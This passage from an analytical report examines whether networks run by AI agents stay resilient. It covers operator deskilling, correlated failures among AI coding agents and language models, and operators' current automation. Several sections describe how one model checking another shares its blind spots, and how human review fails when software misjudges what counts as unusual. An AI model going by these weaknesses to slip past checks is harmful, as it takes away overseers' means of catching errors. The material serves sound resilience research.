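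Studies of partly automated cars have measured how long drivers take to resume control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles. In one large collection of results, studies' average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Some drivers need far longer than the average, so a car that allows only the average time will leave many of them unprepared.

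A driver may respond by turning the wheel before understanding the situation. Network staff usually have to understand a fault before they can do anything useful, so their takeover times are more likely to be minutes or hours. They may also be responsible for many systems at once. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control*, 32 people supervised simulated autonomous ships, and did worse when they had three ships to watch, little time, or no software to help them decide. The technician in Springfield who misread the Hinsdale fire alarms in 1988 was watching 41 telephone exchanges.

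Some failures happen too fast for anyone to take over, as when AT&T's switches failed within seconds in 1990. Bainbridge concluded that a process that can fail this quickly needs a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the process.

### Scheduled practice and drills

Bainbridge proposed that plant operators should control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. Some American industries now require something similar, as Gan and Gan (2026) describe in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. A reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence, roughly a tenth of full-time hours. Those who fall short must work 40 hours under supervision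 before they return. Reactor operators also take a test every year and rehearse specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary. Airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days.

Some evidence suggests that recent practice helps. In a 2016 study that Gan and Gan cite, Haslbeck and Hoermann tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual landing approach. Recent flying predicted their performance better than total experience did. The researchers did not assign anyone to fly more or less, so pilots with more recent practice may have differed in other ways.

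Regulators may also not track whether operators follow their advice. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was not well equipped to determine how often pilots did so.

Drills probably work best when they resemble the real problem. Seven of the pilots in the 747 study said their regular training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the failed instruments no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that such training repeats a few familiar faults. The comparison is weak because there were so few pilots, but Bainbridge had already pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general methods of diagnosis as well as particular responses.

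For a network run by AI agents, a useful drill would switch the agents off, give staff a fault they had not seen, and measure how long they took to find it. Their results with the agents on would be a poor guide to how they would do without them. In the logic-puzzle experiment of *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help did worse once that help was removed. However, a drill on a live network is risky, and a drill on a simulator can't test anything its designers left out.

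Less evidence supports rotating staff between manual and automated work. The Polish centres in effect did this by switching the software on and off by date. If the decline there was real, regular days without AI did not prevent it. The alternative is to change the automation. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) argues that skill depends on whether an assistant replaces people's thinking or leaves some of it to them. An AI agent could, for example, ask an engineer for a diagnosis before giving its own, but this would slow the repair, and companies buy agents largely for speed.

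### Whether reliable automation makes up for lost skill

Letting some skills lapse may be sensible if the automation hardly ever fails. Gan and Gan illustrate the trade-off with a model of an organisation that uses an automatic checker to help people find errors. With a mediocre checker, people and machine together detect 86.8% of errors, and people alone detect 75% when the checker first stops. With an excellent checker, they detect 99.3% together, but the organisation stops paying for routine practice, and people alone detect only 21.5% when the checker first stops.

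Suppose the checker is out of service 1% of the time, and people's unaided detection rate stays at its initial level. The organisation with the mediocre checker misses about 13% of all errors, and the one with the excellent checker misses about 1.5%. By that measure, giving up practice was a good decision. But more than half of the errors the second organisation misses occur during the 1% of the time when the checker is down. The total number of missed errors is the right measure if each error does separate, limited harm, but if many errors at once can stop a network, the second organisation has reduced its frequent small losses while taking on the risk of a rare large one.

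These numbers come from assumptions, and in the model people's detection recovers as they start practising again. Still, the example shows that average reliability can't settle the question, because it also matters whether anything else will keep the service going when the automation fails.

Suppose an automatic system fails on one day in 1,000, and that staff can save the service in 60% of failures if they are in practice and 20% if they are out of practice.

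| Other fallback | Service lost, staff in practice | Service lost, staff out of practice |
|---|---|---|
| None | Once in 2,500 days | Once in 1,250 days |
| A separate system that works 99% of the time | Once in 250,000 days | Once in 125,000 days |
| The same, but half of the main system's faults also stop it | About once in 5,000 days | About once in 2,500 days |

Skill halves the risk in every row, but in the second row the risk is so small that a company could reasonably decide against paying for practice. The case for giving up skill therefore depends on having another fallback that has enough capacity, that customers can reach, and that does not share the automation's faults. In 1990, MCI's and Sprint's networks did not share AT&T's fault, but AT&T's duplicate processors did. A second AI agent built on the same model might well belong in the third row.

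Bainbridge wrote that manual skill is also less important when a process is cheap and simple to shut down, because it can shut down automatically and wait for a repair. This suits a factory machine much better than a telephone network, where a shutdown is itself an outage and cuts off emergency calls.

### When the staff have gone

The studies of pilots and doctors all tested people who still had the job, so they don't measure the effect of employing fewer people. Cutting staff can reduce a company's capacity to work manually much more than loss of skill does. For example, 100 people who each lose 20% of their speed can still do the work of 80, but if the company keeps only ten of them, they can do the work of ten even if they stay in perfect practice.

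Companies sometimes get former staff back. Retired employees helped at Norsk Hydro in 2019, as former telephone attendants had done in New Zealand in 1918. But this source of help runs out if a company stops training people in manual work. If careers last 30 years and ages are evenly spread, a third of those who know the work will have retired within ten years, and the rest will not have done it for a decade.

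*AI Debris* (2026) points out that an organisation that removes a failed AI system may be short of skilled staff and of knowledge that nobody wrote down. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* claims that written playbooks can preserve what senior engineers know. Playbooks may do so for familiar faults, but Bainbridge argued that no set of procedures covers every possibility, and that people are there to fill the gaps.

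A company may also hesitate to pay for skills that its staff could take to a competitor. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) presents an economic model of this decision, in which keeping less skilled workers involved in a task reduces output now but raises their skill and earning capacity later. The company bears the immediate loss, and if a worker leaves, it also loses part of the later benefit.

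Hiring again after a failure takes time. Gan and Gan calculate that an organisation that loses 10% of its capability each period, and whose new training takes four periods to become effective, must start with 37% more capability than it needs. Training begun during a network outage that lasts hours comes too late to help, so the company can rely only on people it already employs or can call in.

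## Experiments on whether AI agents make the same mistakes

A company without enough skilled people may use a second AI agent to check the first or take over from it. The more often both agents fail on the same problem, the less protection this gives. Researchers have measured these shared failures in computer programs, exam questions, forecasts and simulated trades, but not yet in agents running a network. The oldest experiment tested people, and a 2026 repetition allows a fairly direct comparison between people and AI agents.

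### Twenty-seven programmers and one specification

N-version programming uses separately written programs to check one another. By the mid-1980s the Airbus A310 used two such programs to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways used two to control signals around Gothenburg. If the outputs of the Swedish programs differed, the signals turned red. Comparing outputs doesn't protect against both programs making the same mistake, because their outputs then match.

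Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programmers who work separately make different mistakes. They recruited 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program that took simulated radar readings and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students could not discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million tests and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from the matching output of a carefully checked reference program.

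Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the average was 702 failures in a million tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Students at both universities made the same mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give a different answer after rounding. More than one programmer forgot one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and the most experienced real-time programmer in the group shared several faults with the others.

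Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they had examined only one aspect of the method, whether the versions fail independently. Their published counts of how many programs failed on each test imply that a vote among three randomly chosen programs would have failed far less often than a single program, about 37 times in a million on average compared with 702.

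In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, written for NASA, Butler and Finelli argued that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent at the extreme reliability life-critical systems need.

### The same specification for AI coding agents

Ron and colleagues gave the 1986 specification to five coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. The agents used 23 AI models between them and wrote in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Twelve of the others produced no usable program, five crashed and four gave wrong answers. The researchers then ran the 48 accepted programs on a million new tests.

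| | Students, 1986 | AI coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Tests on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | About 126 | About 115 |
| Average failures for a vote of three | About 37 | 131 |

Like the students' programs, the agents' programs shared errors, but voting among three programs still cut average failures by two-thirds. Of the 17,296 possible trios, 11,844 (68%) never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. The worst trio failed 419 times and the worst single program 10,469 times.

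Voting nevertheless helped the agents much less than the students. It reduced the students' average failures by a factor of 19 and the agents' by a factor of three. The two experiments used different random tests, so the figures are not perfectly comparable, but the gap is large. It is also surprising, because the students' programs failed together ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent, and the agents' programs only 3.7 times as often.

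The explanation is how many programs failed on the same test. The published totals for the agents fit a pattern of 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 tests and two others sharing ten failures. In that pattern, 5,406 trios would include at least two of the 18 and 46 would include both of the other two, for a total of 5,452, which is exactly the number of trios that failed. The students' programs failed together on more tests, but usually only two, three or four failed at once, so a random trio seldom contained two that were wrong.

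On this reconstruction, the vote removed almost every failure that belonged to a single program and few of the shared ones:

| Average failures in a million tests | One program | Vote of three |
|---|---|---|
| On the 419 shared tests | 157 | 131 |
| On all other tests | 230 | Less than 1 |

About nine-tenths of the 230 came from one very poor program. Without it, a vote of three would have reduced the average number of failures from 173 to 123, a useful but much smaller gain. A vote of five among all the programs would still have failed about 111 times. A vote of all 48 would never have failed, because the 18 would always have been outvoted.

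The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. When the points lie nearly in a line, the smallest circle around them passes through only the outer two. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be far larger, and concluded that the points did not fit. Some programs by one Gemini model failed because the specification was ambiguous about how to measure an angle.

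Acceptance tests were unlikely to catch the shared mistake, because a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests.

### Changing the agent, the language or the model

Ron and colleagues also compared every pair of programs that had failed at least once, to see whether a different agent or language made the failures less alike.

| Pairs of programs | Pairs that failed on exactly the same tests |
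|---|---|
| Same agent | 34 of 52 (65%) |
| Different agents | 87 of 158 (55%) |
| Same language | 40 of 64 (63%) |
| Different languages | 81 of 146 (55%) |

Either change seems to help a little. The evidence is weak, because nearly all the identical pairs come from one group of 16 programs, and the percentages could have changed if a few attempts had gone differently. Within each language, the programs also failed together on 419 tests. If they had failed independently, the expected number would be 24 for Python, five for Rust and three for Pascal.

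None of the 11 accepted Codex programs failed, so no trio of them would have failed either. About a third of all possible trios failed at least once. A company that seeks variety may therefore give up quality to get it, though nobody could have known from the acceptance tests which agent to choose.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in a broader experiment, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, which used 224 programming-contest problems, 12 models, five languages and three styles of prompt. After they discarded programs that failed basic tests, single programs were fully correct 88% of the time, and voting among five programs raised this to 91%. That gain was 44% of what voting would have achieved if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was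 only 24%.

Using one language for all five lowered the figure to 37%, and using one style of prompt lowered it to 42%. If this carries over to networks, giving copies of an agent different instructions would add little independence. But the prompts differed only in general style, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning or an unusual solution, so more specific instructions might add more. No pair of models beat the best single model, which was right 98% of the time.

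Nogueira and colleagues also read roughly 650 faulty programs. Programs that failed on different tests often contained the same mistake, so counting only failures on the same test can miss shared faults. Failures also coincided more on extreme inputs, such as the largest permitted values, than on ordinary ones. Engineers usually add backups to handle extreme conditions, but these results suggest that backups are least independent in those conditions.

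None of these comparisons shows why the programs failed together. Models may learn the same mistake from similar training data, but some problems are also harder for everyone, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. The students in the 1986 experiment shared mistakes in geometry even though they had no common training data.

### Models that choose the same wrong answer

Multiple-choice questions let researchers compare many more models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used the published answers on two leaderboards to examine questions that both models in a pair got wrong.

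| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

They also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés matched 30 jobs. Measured against human ratings, the errors of two typical models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65.

More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Coming from the same company added two percentage points. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the predicted share rose to 74%. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy added only about five points, while sharing a company or a basic design added about seven each.

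Random choice is a weak baseline for measuring shared errors, because examiners write some wrong answers to be tempting, and people choose those too. Weak models may also guess, which scatters their errors, while strong models may mainly miss questions with a tempting wrong answer. Some of the strong models' apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key, in which case their agreement is a sign of skill.

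Higher correlation also does not necessarily mean more joint failures. Suppose two models are both wrong on the same 20% of questions and choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, so they make the same mistake on 12% of questions. Two better models that are both wrong on 6% of questions, and agree in 74% of those cases, make the same mistake on 4.4%. The better pair is safer on average, though comparing its two answers reveals a smaller share of the cases in which both are wrong.

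Shared errors matter most when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues graded models by using other models' answers as the answer key. Each model used as a judge overrated the models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistakes. An AI agent that approves another agent's repairs could have the same weakness.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. Models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting provided no way to identify which one.

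*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. Earlier research typically found correlations between 0.1 and 0.3 among human forecasters, but on other questions, so the comparison is rough. Averaging three forecasts removes only 15% of the error variance when their errors have a correlation of 0.77, compared with 53% when the correlation is 0.2.

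### Agreement as a sign of correctness

An operator might let an agent act without review whenever its repeated answers agree. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested how safe this is. In a graduate course, 53 students asked three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 difficult science and mathematics questions, repeating each question 50 times. On 77% of the science questions, the largest model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time. That answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

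With ordinary prompts, the middle-sized model was that consistent on 62% of the same questions and wrong in 36% of those cases. GPT-4.1 is old by late-2026 standards, but Ding saw a similar pattern in three newer Claude models. The largest of these was the most consistent, but the middle-sized one was the most accurate.

Models from different companies can also agree on a wrong answer. In a small test, Ding paired GPT-4.1 with each of three Claude models and looked at science questions that both models in a pair got wrong. The pairs chose the same wrong answer on 10 of 15, 10 of 14 and 6 of 12 questions. Each model's general preference for certain options would explain only 27 to 38% agreement. Only the first two results are statistically significant.

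Some of the consistency came from the order of the options rather than the subject. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content as before on only 56% of questions.

More consistent answers were more likely to be right in all 12 comparisons, but the link was weak. It is therefore reasonable to call a person when answers disagree, though agreement is only weak evidence that no one is needed.

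### The theory of algorithmic monoculture

Economists and computer scientists call it *algorithmic monoculture* when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalised the idea in 2021 and showed that a shared algorithm can leave society worse off even if it is the most accurate choice for each user.

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) give the example of two firms hiring from a pool in which half the applicants are highly productive. A CV and a letter are equally informative. If both firms judge applicants by CV, 69% of the people they hire are highly productive. If one firm uses letters instead, the figure is 73%, because one firm can then hire good applicants whom the other has misjudged. Network operators could face a similar problem if each sensibly buys the most reliable agent and they all end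 up with the same weakness.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes errors caused by chance in the algorithm from errors caused by unrepresentative training data. Running more copies of a model helps only with the first kind, which a new run may correct.

If a rare kind of case makes up a share p of all cases, a training set of 1/p examples contains one such case on average, but there is about a 37% chance that it contains none. Every model trained on that set may then fail on that kind of case. With t times as much data, the chance of having no such case falls to roughly e<sup>−t</sup>, so lowering it to one in 1,000 takes about seven times as much data.

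A rare network fault could be such a case. But the theorem concerns simple classifiers, and an AI agent may be able to diagnose an unfamiliar fault from a manual. A monoculture of agents would be most exposed to faults that neither examples nor manuals cover.

Identical agents can also cause problems when each makes a sensible choice. Ballestero and colleagues gave people and 16 models open-ended prompts, such as to name a city, and rewarded them for answering differently from a partner. Pairs of people gave the same answer 4% of the time, while two copies of the same model did so 27% of the time. Pairs of different models matched less often than copies did, but still more often than people.

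If a cable fails and many agents move their traffic to the same spare route, they may overload it. Ordinary routing software can divide traffic by a fixed rule, so a company does not have to leave the choice of route to the agents.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists "monoculture collapse" as one of six ways an organisation's agents can fail as a group. The list helps with planning tests but does not give the probability of such a collapse.

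### AI traders in a simulated market

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, doubt that buying from more suppliers solves the problem. They showed seven models 64 market situations with different prices, trends, volatility and analysts' opinions, and asked each model how much it would buy or sell. They then removed the part of each decision explained by the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and compared what was left.

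These remainders were more alike in more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

If N traders have remainders with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is:

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second does not. Ross and colleagues estimated the second term at 0.010, compared with a variance of 0.021 for one model. Mixing models could therefore remove at most about half of the variance.

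The researchers also ran markets in which AI models replaced some or all of the traders that acted at random. When traders had accurate information, the price stayed closer to the true value as the number of AI traders rose. In another version, every trader received eight comments each round claiming that the stated value was 25 to 30% too high. When all the traders were AI models, the price was five to seven times further from the true value than in a market of random traders. Each market used only one family of models, so this experiment can't show whether a mixture of families would have resisted the false comments.

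The evidence about suppliers is limited. Seven models form only 21 pairs, and if the seven came from the eight that Ross and colleagues list, only three pairs shared a company. A moderate effect of sharing a supplier could easily go unnoticed. The remainders also include reactions to trends and analysts as well as errors, so capable models may look alike partly because they interpret the same information sensibly.

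### Do the voting and market results conflict?

| | Programs by coding agents | Simulated traders |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Produce the one correct output | Decide how much to buy or sell |
| How the decisions combine | The majority overrules the minority | All orders add up |
| Measure of similarity | Failures on the same test | Correlation after removing the response to the price gap |
| Effect of combining | Average failures fell from 387 to 131 | Variance could fall from 0.021 to about 0.010 |

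The two results are compatible. A vote can completely remove the effect of one very bad program, while a market only dilutes a bad trader among the others. Removing that effect accounts for most of the improvement that Ron and colleagues measured. The vote reduced failures by only a sixth on the mistakes that many programs shared. In both experiments, combining different systems helped until only the shared errors were left.

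The studies also tested different kinds of diversity. Nogueira and colleagues compared copies of one model with a mixture of models, and the mixture clearly did better. Ross and colleagues compared pairs of different models to see whether it mattered that they came from different companies. An operator with two identical agents should expect some benefit from replacing one with a different model, but choosing one from another company may not add much.

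The results conflict more on capability. Kim and colleagues and Ross and colleagues found that better models were more alike, while Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger coding models had less correlated failures. The difference in tasks may explain this. Weak coding models often made the same elementary mistakes, such as using a method too slow for large inputs, and strong models avoided these mistakes. On exam questions, weak models may guess, which would make their errors less alike. If so, exam results are a poor guide to whether better agents would fail together on a network. Developers have also released stronger models since these experiments.

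### Testing agents on a network under fault

None of these experiments tests agents running a network during a fault. An agent doing that job has to gather its own evidence, and its actions change what it sees next. This could reduce shared errors, because an agent may notice that a repair has failed and try something else. It could also increase them if several agents trust the same false alarm. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tests a measure that predicts joint failures from how differently models behave. The measure had modest success on benchmark questions, and the next step is to apply it to agents that use tools.

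Three benchmarks come closer to the working conditions of such agents. *CTBench* (2026) tests fault-finding in a telecom network with equipment from several makers. *FaulT-Bench* (2026) gives agents fault reports that blame the wrong device or describe a fault that does not exist. In *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026), agents search for pairs of failures that would overload an electricity grid. None of the three appears to report how often several agents fail on the same case.

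*Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026) tested four agents on the same grid studies. In one study, agents put cost ahead of whether the grid could work because the prompt mentioned cost first. They also struggled with the vague phrase "most critical lines" and missed a line whose failure would leave no workable way to run the grid. This suggests that different models can fail for the same reason if they share instructions, but four agents on one task are too few to estimate how often that happens.

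A better experiment could use identical copies of a simulated telephone network and about 200 faults. Some would be in the manuals and some would be new, and some would come with misleading alarms. It might run as follows:

1. Form five groups: copies of one agent, different models with the same instructions, different models with different instructions and tools, human crews trained on the same course, and human crews trained at different companies.
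2. Give each agent or crew a fault to handle alone, with a time limit. Record whether it restores service, what it does and how many customer minutes it loses.
3. Run each agent on each fault ten times, to distinguish bad luck from a weakness that every copy has.
4. Put several agents or crews in charge of neighbouring parts of one network, and count how often one party's mistake causes a failure elsewhere.

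Experiments need to compare agents with human crews who were trained alike. People who take the same course and use the same manual share blind spots too, and difficult faults would raise joint failures in every group. Agents could therefore fail together more often than if their failures were independent, yet be no worse than the people they replace. If agents and crews fail equally often overall, a difference in how often members of each group fail together is better evidence of what replacing the crews would change.

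The human part would be expensive but possible. If 20 crews each handled 40 faults, four crews could attempt each of the 200 faults, which gives 1,200 comparisons between pairs of crews. If each crew failed on 10% of faults and failures were independent, both crews would be expected to fail in 12 of those comparisons. The experiment could detect three times that number, but not a small excess. At an hour per fault, each crew would need about a week.

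The experiment should also test agents as checkers of each other's repairs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a suitable measure, which divides the checker's miss rate on the first agent's bad repairs by its miss rate on bad repairs from an independent source. If those rates are 30% and 10%, the ratio is three, which means the checker shares some of the first agent's blind spots. A ratio of one would indicate independence.

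Researchers should publish how many agents or crews failed on each fault, as Knight and Leveson did for each test in 1986. The coding agents looked more independent than the students when judged only by the number of coincident failures, yet voting helped the agents less. Explaining that result requires knowing how many programs failed at once. Teams that run today's network and grid benchmarks could publish the same counts for agents without running new tests.

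## AI agents in working networks and the suppliers they share

Telecom companies already run AI agents on live networks, mostly for narrow tasks such as adjusting mobile masts near a crowd. The chance that agents at different companies fail together depends largely on what they have in common, and some large operators share a supplier.

### What Deutsche Telekom lets its agents do

Deutsche Telekom, Germany's largest telecom company, has described its agents in unusual detail. In November 2025 it introduced RAN Guardian, a group of agents for the radio access network, the masts and antennas that connect phones. In their first month the agents started more than 100 corrective actions by themselves at Christmas markets, according to Geelen, in *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience*. The company's launch announcement, also by Geelen, describes three steps:

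1. One agent searches public websites and social media for coming events, estimates how many people will attend, and checks what it has found.
2. Another compares the expected crowd with the capacity of nearby antennas. It watches the network during the event and recommends changes if demand gets too high.
3. A third carries out the changes, for example by reallocating capacity or altering settings, and records the results.

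Few of these checks lead to a change. During the carnival season of February 2026, the agents covered about 130 large events served by 611 mobile sites. Only five sites reached peak load, and the agents adjusted those five. A mistake in those adjustments would probably have slowed mobile data at a parade rather than caused a regional outage.

The company says the agents save a lot of time, but its figures vary. The launch announcement says they cut a job of about an hour to a few minutes, while the later one says they cut hours of work to about a minute. Neither announcement explains how the company measured the time saved.

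Ahmed Hafez, a senior vice president at Deutsche Telekom, described the company's controls on its AI agents at a 2025 conference, as reported in TelecomTV's *Deutsche Telekom outlines rapid progress towards being AI native*. The company lets agents make most decisions themselves and can limit the risk by restricting an agent to a fixed list of safe actions. Staff monitor the results and can stop the agents at any point.

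A fixed list of permitted actions prevents one agent from doing something drastic, but it gives less protection against many agents choosing the same action at once. Reducing one antenna's power may be harmless while neighbouring antennas cover the area, but not if their agents reduce power too.

Deutsche Telekom has also reported that about 70% of its network incidents in 2024 ended without human intervention, and its target is 90% (de Looper, 2026, *Deutsche Telekom’s OpenAI partnership has scaled from pilot to full production*). RAN Guardian did not exist in 2024, so older automation must have handled most of these incidents. At 90%, staff would handle 100 of every 1,000 incidents instead of 300. They would get a third as much practice, probably on the hardest cases, which is the situation Bainbridge warned about.

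The company's larger plan is MINDR, a system of agents that would diagnose and repair faults across the whole network, including the core. Deutsche Telekom announced MINDR in early 2026 and planned the first working releases for later that year. In October, Tomás (2026) reported in *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation* that the company wanted increasingly autonomous networks but would keep human approval for critical changes. Human approval matters much more in the core than at a carnival, because core failures cut off most of Rogers' customers in 2022 and most of Optus's in 2023.

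### How autonomous are other networks?

Network operators describe their progress toward automation on a 0-to-5 scale from TM Forum, an industry body. The scale covers five tasks: noticing what is happening, working out why, deciding what to do, doing it, and setting the goal. At Level 4, software does the first four tasks and shares the goal-setting with people. At Level 5, software does all five.

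A company can reach Level 4 for one job while people do most of the rest. NBN Co, which runs Australia's national broadband network, earned a Level 4 rating in June 2026 for handling a weather condition that bends radio signals and weakens fixed wireless service (Telecoms Tech News, 2026). An AI agent monitors performance, finds the cause of a problem, carries out a fix and reverses it if necessary. It works without people "in the standard operational flow", which implies that staff still handle unusual cases.

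By June, TM Forum had awarded 40 such ratings to 17 operators. The figures for whole companies are lower. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* reports that 21% of respondents to TM Forum's survey put their company at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier. With only 125 respondents, the two-point rise could easily be chance.

Other counts differ. TM Forum places most operators between Levels 2 and 3, while a study by the consultancy Accenture put 79% at Level 0 or 1. TM Forum reports that 81% of operators aim to reach Level 4 or above by 2030, while Accenture found that only 22% expect to, though operators may aim for a level they don't expect to reach. TM Forum has also found its own assessment tool too subjective, so the levels are at best a rough guide.

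The industry's engineers are cautious about giving networks more autonomy. NGMN's *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), from an alliance of mobile operators, describes today's automation as Level 2 or 3 and lists gaps to close before operators can trust Level 4. Analysys Mason's *Lessons from DTW Ignite 2026 that will change the rules for OSS* (2026) reports that many operators have AI trials that look good under controlled conditions but can't move to live networks. Pearce (2026), in *Autonomous networks are one thing*, describes agents that analyse data, find faults and recommend actions, with independent action as a longer-term ambition. Deutsche Telekom and NBN Co have gone further, but only for particular jobs.

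The research firm TeckNexus follows 50 operators and found none that had removed the human reviewer from unusual cases, according to Telecoms Tech News. Human review protects a network only if the software identifies a case as unusual. In AT&T's 1998 outage, the monitoring software classified a flood of false messages as normal recovery traffic, and an AI agent could make the same kind of error.

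### Electricity grids

Grid operators have published less about agents than telecom companies have, and their best-known uses of agents do not involve controlling equipment. In July 2025 MIT Technology Review reported that California's grid operator planned to test Genie, a generative AI product that reads reports of equipment outages, which engineers had been searching themselves.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from America's cybersecurity agency, CISA, and eight partners, describes a similar division. Typically, machine-learning models that predict faults or detect unusual readings work close to the physical equipment, and language models work in the business offices, perhaps on data exported from the control network. According to the guidance, equipment makers also increasingly build AI into their devices,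 for instance to predict changes in grid frequency, and some of these devices may need an internet connection to function. A power company could therefore come to depend on an AI supplier without deciding to buy an agent.

### Whether companies have cut staff

According to Fierce Network, China Mobile says it needs over 30% less labour for back-end operations and maintenance after reaching Level 4 in its network operations centres. The company's figure could mean fewer hours on these tasks, fewer jobs, or both.

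Elsewhere it is hard to separate AI from other reasons for cutting jobs. TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (7-13 Nov 2026)* (2026) listed AI-driven job cuts among the week's main stories. But Blackman's *Virgin Media O2 slashes costs as fiber retreat and job cuts loom* (2026) attributed the large cuts that Virgin Media O2 announced that month to falling revenue, lost subscribers and the cost of fibre. Shabeer's *Telecom Workforce Costs in 2026* (2026) found that operators were reducing employee numbers without consistently reducing staff costs. Deutsche Telekom has said little about jobs, which de Looper calls possibly the most telling gap in its account.

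Judging a network's resilience requires knowing how many people could diagnose and fix it with the agents switched off, and companies don't publish that number. Total employment is not a substitute, because a company could close half its shops without losing anyone who can repair a router.

### The same model

Agents at separate companies could fail together because they share a model, a provider, an update, a set of tools or instructions, or a source of data.

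The model may be the hardest of these to see from outside, because two operators could choose different products from different companies and still end up with the same model. Deutsche Telekom built RAN Guardian with Google's Gemini models and is extending it to its companies in the Czech Republic and Croatia. TelcoTitans' *All DTW Ignite (TM Forum) articles* reports that Vodafone is working with Google Cloud on network operations that detect and correct problems automatically, though this partnership does not establish which model Vodafone will use.

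There is no known case of one model's mistake causing failures at several network operators. The evidence that this could happen comes from laboratory experiments, in which different models often made the same mistakes and voting helped copies of one model less than it helped a mixture of models.

A shared model can also weaken the checks inside one company. In MINDR, several agents assess one another's explanations of a fault to reduce false alarms, according to Deutsche Telekom (2026). If all of them run on Gemini, they may agree on a wrong explanation. These checks should still catch random errors, such as one agent misreading a log.

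### The same provider

Agents usually reach their model over the internet, so a provider's outage can stop all the agents that use it at once. Google Cloud had such an outage on 12 June 2025. Google's incident report traces it to new code in the system that checks whether each customer request is permitted. The code could not handle blank fields, so when a policy with blank fields spread to every region within seconds, the checking programs crashed around the world.

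Google's engineers identified the cause within ten minutes and had a switch that could turn off the faulty code. Most regions recovered in about two hours. One large region took longer because so many programs restarted at once that they overloaded a database, much as returning phones overloaded AT&T Mobility in 2024. The affected services included Vertex AI, which Google's customers use to run AI models. Deutsche Telekom has since built MINDR on Vertex AI.

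Companies that depended on Google could do little except wait. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, kept part of a storage service on Google's cloud. That service failed for about two and a half hours, and people could not log in to company systems that Cloudflare protected. In its report, Cloudflare accepted responsibility for relying on Google's cloud and said it would end that dependence.

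An outage of this kind would do limited harm to a mobile network today. RAN Guardian does not carry calls, so masts would presumably keep their last settings and staff would lose some help. The harm would be greater if the outage coincided with a storm or a cut cable and the company no longer had enough staff to cope without the agents.

The best-documented recent failure of a cloud provider began late on 19 October 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS). No AI agent caused it. Two copies of an ordinary program collided while updating the address records of DynamoDB, a database service in northern Virginia. Amazon's summary describes the sequence:

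1. One copy of the program was running unusually slowly, with an old set of records still to apply.
2. A second copy applied a newer set and began deleting old ones.
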